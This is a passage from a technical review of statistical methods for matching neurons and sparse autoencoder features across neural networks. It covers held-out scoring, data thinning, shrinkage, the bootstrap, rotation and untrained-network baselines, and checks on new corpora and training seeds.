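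The proof assumes that the response is normal with a known covariance between observations. For a unit's activations on 10 million tokens, the covariance matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries. Sparse autoencoder features are also far from normal. Applying the conditional formula to the correlations instead of the tokens relaxes both requirements, because an average over many independent documents is roughly normal and the researcher can estimate $s$ by resampling documents. This approach still fails for a feature that fires 20 times in the corpus. The simple cut-off at the runner-up also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is false for near-duplicates.

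### Dividing each correlation instead of the tokens

Holding out text divides the sample. Data thinning divides each measured value into two independent parts. Suppose that $Y$, a correlation on Fisher's scale, is normal with a known variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher draws random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, then computes

$$Y_{\text{sel}}=\varepsilon Y+\xi,\qquad Y_{\text{inf}}=(1-\varepsilon)Y-\xi$$

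The covariance of the two parts is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2=0$, which makes jointly normal variables independent. The researcher picks the partner with the highest $Y_{\text{sel}}$ and estimates its true value by $Y_{\text{inf}}/(1-\varepsilon)$. Ordinary formulas then give a valid test and size estimate.

With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ the estimate has variance $2\sigma^2$, the same as scoring on half the tokens. Thinning therefore has no advantage for a researcher who can split the text. It helps someone who has only the correlation table, such as a reader checking a published comparison. Neufeld and colleagues make the same point about any problem where each candidate has only one number and there is no sample to split.

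Everything rests on knowing $\sigma^2$. If the true variance is $s^2$ and the researcher uses $\sigma^2$, the errors of two equal parts correlate at

$$\frac{s^2-\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the tokens hold a quarter as many independent observations as the researcher assumes, the errors in the two thinned parts have a correlation of 0.6, and about two thirds of the inflation remains. If they hold a hundredth as many, the correlation is 0.98 and thinning removes almost none of the inflation. Treating tokens as independent is as damaging here as in the permutation test. When candidates share errors, information also leaks from matching to scoring unless the added noise is correlated between candidates in the same way.

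Data fission, a relative of thinning, allows the two parts to be dependent and bases the estimate on the second part's distribution given the first. Thinning is impossible for a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a feature fires on a token, but statisticians have applied fission to binary data. The calculation is harder, and standard software does not perform it.

In their review, Neufeld and colleagues tested these methods on gene activity in single cells, where the methods' assumptions are doubtful. They took 1,000 cells of a single type, divided them into two clusters, and tested each of 1,000 genes for a difference between the clusters. Because there were no real groups, the p-values should have been uniform. Both versions of thinning still produced too many small p-values, probably because the data did not follow the assumed distributions, and fission did slightly better. Conditional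 inference gave p-values reasonably close to uniform, but slight changes to how the researchers built the dataset made its results much worse.

### Shrinkage and the bootstrap

Shrinkage pulls every measured correlation towards the average of its group, and pulls harder when the measurements are noisy. If the candidates' true values on Fisher's scale are normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, the best estimate for candidate $j$ is

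$$\hat\zeta_j=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(z_j-m)$$

The researcher can apply this shrinkage to the winner without further correction for having chosen it. García Rasines and Young describe this as the typical Bayesian view, in which selection does not change the conclusion once the data are known, and note that they and several other statisticians have challenged it. The argument depends on the assumed distribution of true values. For a given unit, this distribution is far from normal, because most candidates have almost no correlation with the unit and one or two may correlate strongly. With 400 observations and 36,864 candidates, of which one has a true correlation of 0.9 and the rest have none, the formula shrinks the real partner's estimated correlation to about 0.03. A better model would combine a large group near zero with a few large values, but the researcher would have to estimate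 the shape of the second group from very few examples.

The bootstrap can estimate the optimism, which is how much matching and scoring on the same activations inflates the score. The researcher resamples documents with replacement, repeats the matching on each resample, and records how much higher the chosen pair scores on the resample than on the original data. The researcher then averages this difference over many resamples and subtracts the average from the in-sample score.

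The bootstrap removes only part of the bias when candidates are tied, because resamples are drawn as if the measured correlations were the true ones. Noise has already spread these correlations apart, so the tied candidates no longer look tied. With independent normal errors of equal size, the bootstrap removes $1/\sqrt2$ of the bias, or about 71 per cent. The table compares the average results for three kinds of unit. Shrinkage uses the true mean and spread of the candidates' correlations, and thinning uses the true standard error.

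| Method | 20 candidates at 0.45, 400 observations | No partner among 36,864, 1,000 observations | One partner at 0.9 among 36,864, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample score | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Bootstrap | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Normal shrinkage | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Thinning | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Neither shrinkage nor the bootstrap, used this way, provides a significance test. But the bootstrap makes no assumption about the distribution of activations and preserves dependence within documents, so it is a sensible fallback when the corpus is too small to split.

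### Scoring by a different quantity

Under the independence rule, a researcher comparing two autoencoders trained on the same layer can match their features by activations and score each pair by the cosine similarity of its decoder weights. A chance pattern in the text may produce a wrong match, but it cannot raise any pair's score, because the decoder weights are fixed.

Features from two different language models have decoder directions in different spaces, so the cosine between them has no meaning. A researcher can still pair the features by activation correlation, then check whether features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. Token noise tends to lower this agreement by adding wrong pairs. Randomly chosen pairs are a fair baseline because the matching didn't use the geometry. One-to-one pairing is safer because if several neighbouring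 features share one partner, the distance between their partners is zero, which automatically raises the agreement.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by their importance on text, then scores them by comparing decoder weights. It measures a feature's importance as the increase in the model's prediction error when the feature is set to zero. A feature counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with at least one decoder direction in an autoencoder trained from another random start. In five models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features were shared, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of the whole dictionary. Noise in the importance ranking could not have directly changed the cosines, so circular scoring does not explain the low figure.

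The sharing rate comes from matching on weights alone, so only picking the best of many candidates could inflate it. GPT-2 has 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, and the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.13, far below the 0.7 threshold. In a replication with ten random starts, requiring one-to-one pairs changed the baseline rates for the top 50 features by less than 0.3 percentage points.

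Chance matters more for a smaller similarity reported in the same paper. Many of the important features partly followed one direction that dominates the activations. After matching the 50 most important features by cosine similarity, the researchers removed that direction from both features in each pair, and the remaining similarity averaged 0.165 in GPT-2. The cosine used to choose partners included this remaining similarity, so the search favoured pairs where it was high, and 0.165 is not far above what random directions would give. After a change to the training objective, the figure was 0.831, which chance cannot explain.

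### Causal tests and merged networks

A causal test scores a pair by the effects of intervening on its units. For example, the researcher could set each unit to zero in its own network and compare how the two networks' predictions change from token to token. This test needs different text from the matching, because reusing the same tokens would bring back part of the circularity. Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on tokens where it was already inactive, so two units that fired together by accident on the matching tokens will also have effects that coincide by accident there.

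Zhang and colleagues ran an intervention, though not on their matched pairs. They set 98 brain-aligned features of Qwen3-Omni to zero, and its accuracy on OmniBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that each combine an audio clip with a still image, fell from 61.3 to 51.7 per cent. Zeroing a control set of equal size left accuracy at 60.8 per cent. The researchers did not use OmniBench to choose the features, so circular selection cannot explain the loss. But they chose the features by a separate ranking from the one used for matching, and the same intervention had almost no effect on accuracy in the other two models. The result shows that some brain-aligned features affect one model's accuracy, but not whether matched features have the same function in two models.

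An older line of work judges a whole matching at once by merging the networks. Reordering the units of a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change what a network computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, used this freedom to line up two separately trained networks before averaging their weights. For a network of three layers with 512 units each, they count about $10^{3498}$ possible orderings. Their score is the loss barrier,

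$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big)$$

where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the weights of the two networks after reordering and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If the units correspond well, the mixtures work about as well as the originals and the barrier is near zero.

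Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways to find the ordering. One matches activations on the training data, one-to-one within each layer. Another matches the weights without using any data, and it performed about as well in a fraction of the time. They reached a zero barrier between two ResNets, a common type of image network, trained separately on the small images of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, matching greatly improved the mixtures but left a barrier.

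The independence rule applies differently to these methods. A lucky correlation between activations does not lower the merged network's loss, so the barrier is a fair score for the first method, particularly on test images. The third method searches directly for the ordering that minimises the averaged network's loss, so its loss on the training images is an in-sample score, and only its loss on new images is a fair measure. For every method, the barrier is one number for the entire network. It cannot identify which pairs are good, and swapping two near-duplicate units would barely change it.

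## Does a match that survives held-out scoring show that the feature is shared?

Held-out scoring and related methods aim to estimate a pair's true correlation, but a true correlation of, say, 0.4 does not by itself show that two networks share a feature. Two units can be that correlated without responding to the same thing, and a search through tens of thousands of candidates is likely to find such pairs.

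### Sampling error and incidental correlation

Matching on some tokens and scoring on others removes the inflation from sampling error, which also shrinks as the researcher adds tokens. But pairs of unrelated units also differ in their true correlations, and matching favours the highest of those too. A true correlation is incidental if it comes from something other than the feature the researcher has in mind. More tokens only measure an incidental correlation more precisely, and it reappears in fresh tokens from the same source, so a match can survive held-out scoring even if the units don't share the feature.

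Suppose a text uses only 100 words, all equally common and in random order. Each unit in two networks has a fixed, random activation for each word, so the networks have nothing in common. However long the text is, the correlation between two units depends on only 100 pairs of values. The true correlations therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest among 36,864 candidates averages about 0.40. The table compares this text with the earlier case, in which every true correlation is zero.

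| Tokens in each half | All true correlations zero: in-sample / held-out | Text of 100 words: in-sample / held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.40 |

The units in the last row are unrelated, yet optimism is zero and both halves of the data would nearly always give the same partner. Requiring matches to be mutual doesn't help either, because about half of the units in two equally large networks would have a mutual partner, and matching on fresh text would give the same pairs.

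Real text has a much larger vocabulary, but a few common tokens make up a good part of the text. For units that respond to each token in an arbitrary way, the true correlations have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}$, where $p_k$ is token $k$'s share of the text. If a single token makes up 5 per cent of the text, the standard deviation is at least 0.05.

Position in the text can have a larger effect. If a unit correlates with position at 0.8, a candidate does so at 0.7, and they have nothing else in common, their true correlation is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Both units do track position, but the match is no evidence that they share anything else, such as a response to legal language. A researcher can check for this by subtracting each unit's average activation at each position and correlating what remains, which in this example would give zero.

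Even one token per sequence can be enough to make two otherwise unrelated units correlate. Language models often mark the start of a sequence with a special token, and Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to it. Their sequences were 512 tokens long. Suppose two units that are uncorrelated on all other tokens both activate 20 standard deviations above normal on the marker. The marker then adds $400/512\approx0.78$ to each unit's variance of 1 and to their covariance of 0, so the units correlate at $0.78/1.78\approx0.44$. Gurnee and colleagues left the marker, padding and new-line tokens out of their correlations.

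### Comparing with randomly rotated neurons

Their rotation baseline deals with part of what remains. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the second network by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation when the layer is large. Each artificial unit is then a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. For each neuron they found the best match among the real neurons and the best match among the mixtures, and averaged the difference over the four other networks:

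$$\text{excess}_i=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j r^{(m)}_{ij}-\max_j \bar r^{(m)}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with mixture $j$. Both maxima use the same 100 million tokens and the same number of candidates. If a network's neurons were no different from arbitrary directions in the same layer, the excess would be about zero.

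Gurnee and colleagues plot the baseline but don't state its average. Sampling error accounts for at most about 0.014 of the baseline, even at the pessimistic sample size, so the rest is true correlation. The 1,253 neurons (of 98,304) with an excess above 0.5 must have an average baseline below 0.5, because no correlation can exceed 1.

The baseline is high when a signal accounts for much of the layer's variance. Suppose position accounts for 20 per cent of the total variance in a layer of 4,096 neurons. The mixture that happens to weight position most heavily would correlate with position at about 0.88. The unit that correlates with position at 0.8 would then have a baseline of about 0.70, which is higher than the 0.56 it reached with its candidate. If position accounted for only 1 per cent of the variance, the baseline would be about 0.27, and the unit's 0.56 would exceed it by 0.29, which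 is still less than 0.5.

Subtracting the baseline can reject a neuron that has a closer match than one it accepts. A neuron with a best match of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50 fails the test, while one with 0.65 and 0.10 passes. The first fails because random mixtures also pick up much of what it tracks. The baseline is also slightly too lenient for neurons that rarely fire. Mixtures of thousands of neurons have nearly normal activations, so they do not produce the high chance matches that rarely active units can. With 100 million tokens this hardly matters for neurons, but it could matter for the features of a large sparse autoencoder.

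A neuron that passes has a counterpart that matches it better than arbitrary directions do. To find out what the two share, Gurnee and colleagues labelled tokens automatically in several hundred ways and measured how much of a neuron's variance each label explained. The most common universal neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 letters they found a universal neuron that responds to tokens with that letter. Others respond to the previous token or to position. The rotation eliminates matches that any mixture of the layer could have supplied, but two neurons dedicated to position can still pass, and they do share a feature.

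### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

Dravid and colleagues used two other baselines for their count of mutual pairs. In one, they matched untrained networks, with three sets of random weights at each size. They describe the number of pairs as marginal, with no systematic trend as the networks grow, and give the counts only in a plot. In the other, they kept the trained networks but shuffled one network's activations across text positions before computing the correlations. Three shuffles at each size left roughly 20 to 100 pairs.

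The low counts don't fit the pure-noise model, which predicts that half of the neurons have a mutual partner. For Dravid and colleagues' language models, that would be 20,000 to a million pairs. The counts are probably lower because neurons within a network are so strongly correlated that their chance errors point to the same few candidates, and each candidate can form only one mutual pair.

Shuffling pairs each token in one network with a random token in the other, so it removes incidental correlation too, such as that between two units that both track position. The 20 to 100 pairs therefore come from sampling error, and they cannot show how many of the real pairs correlate because of position or common words.

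Untrained networks are more useful here because they read the same text in the same order. If common words and positions were enough to create stable mutual pairs, as in the text of 100 words, untrained networks should have many, but they have few. This supports Dravid and colleagues' conclusion that a larger pool of candidates does not explain why the count grows. It is weaker evidence about any single pair, because training can make networks follow position or token frequency far more closely than random weights do, and we can't tell from an untrained network how many matches that creates.

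In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) found some similarity between two untrained image networks, more than between an untrained network and its trained version. They attributed this to the two untrained networks' weights coming from the same distribution. They compared groups of neurons instead of single units, and two groups matched if a weighted sum of the neurons in either one could reproduce each neuron in the other, up to a set error. They report the values only in plots, and a similarity between groups can't be converted into a correlation between units.

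Wang and colleagues found that trained networks were relatively similar in the layers near the input, and their explanation, that the networks share an input and these layers have few dimensions, does carry over. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights. The cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.19 in 27 dimensions, compared with 0.04 in 512, so any search will tend to find closer matches by chance in an early layer. Even in those layers, very few of the matches they found involved only a small number of neurons.

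### New kinds of text

Both halves of a split contain the same mixture of sources. In Dravid and colleagues' sample of the Pile, code makes up about 12 per cent of the tokens. Suppose two units have average activations three within-source standard deviations higher on code than elsewhere, but respond to unrelated details within code and within prose. The difference in averages adds $0.12\times0.88\times9\approx0.95$ to each unit's variance, so their true correlation on this mixture is $0.95/1.95\approx0.49$. The correlation would also be about 0.49 on held-out documents from the Pile, but zero on code alone or prose alone.

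To test a match on new text, the researcher keeps the recorded pairs and computes their correlations on a different corpus. The new corpus must contain whatever the unit responds to, or a low score may only mean that the unit hardly fired. Several corpora, each containing one kind of text, are better than a second mixture, because one that also had 12 per cent code would reproduce the 0.49.

The evidence so far is limited. Dravid and colleagues compared which pairs the rule selects on real and generated images, but not how similar those pairs are. Their JavaScript test covers only one shared neuron.

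### New training runs

Testing whether a third network would contain the same feature requires training more networks from other random seeds. Scoring the match on more tokens or a new corpus can't show this. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they regarded that as the smallest possible change, and they meant the result as a rough bound on what would survive larger changes.

The researcher has to search each new network for a partner, which reintroduces incidental correlation. In the text of 100 words, the best match in every additional network would have a true correlation of about 0.40. Agreement across many seeds is therefore convincing only if it exceeds a baseline computed for each network, such as the rotated one.

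Reusing networks can make an analysis circular, just as reusing tokens can. If a study picks the neurons that match best across four networks and then reports their agreement in those same four, it favours neurons that happen to match well in those particular networks. If the values are normally distributed, the gap of 0.105 that Gurnee and colleagues found for universal neurons implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 between networks, and an average over four networks has a standard error of about 0.025.

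An error of this size makes the count about 2 per cent too high, if the share of universal neurons falls with the threshold as it did in Nandan and colleagues' data. With a single comparison network, the count would be about 8 per cent too high. Both figures treat the count as an estimate of how many neurons would pass on average over many networks. A sixth network that played no part in choosing the neurons would give an unbiased score.

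If a neuron has a match in each of two other networks, those two matches also need not match each other. For some of their curves, Dravid and colleagues kept a neuron only if it had a mutual partner in each of two other model families, but they did not require the partners to match each other. If a neuron correlates at 0.5 with each partner, the correlation between the partners can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If it correlates at 0.9 with each, the correlation between them must be at least 0.62. A claim that all three networks share a feature therefore requires comparing the two partners directly, unless their correlations with the neuron are high.

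A different training method can change the result. The number of matches between image generators and the vision model DINOv2 grew steadily with model size, but the number for its successor, DINOv3, did not. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this may be because DINOv3's training adds constraints that keep its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. Scoring the DINOv2 matches on held-out images could not have revealed this difference.

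### Choosing a check

Each check holds some things fixed and changes others, so the right one depends on the claim.

| Question | Check | What remains possible after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Did sampling error raise the score? | Score the recorded pairs on held-out documents from the same source | The correlation is incidental |
| Would the matching rule find as many pairs if the inputs did not correspond? | Shuffle one network's inputs and match again | Position or common tokens produce the pairs |
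| Do the design and the common input produce the pairs without training? | Match untrained networks on the same text | Both networks learned to follow a general signal |
| Does the unit match a neuron better than an arbitrary direction? | Subtract the best match after a random rotation | The two share a simpler feature than the researcher supposes |
| Does the pair agree on other kinds of text? | Score the recorded pairs on different corpora | Other networks lack the feature |
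| Does the feature recur when training is repeated? | Match and score in networks from new seeds, with a baseline for each | Other designs or training data would not produce it |
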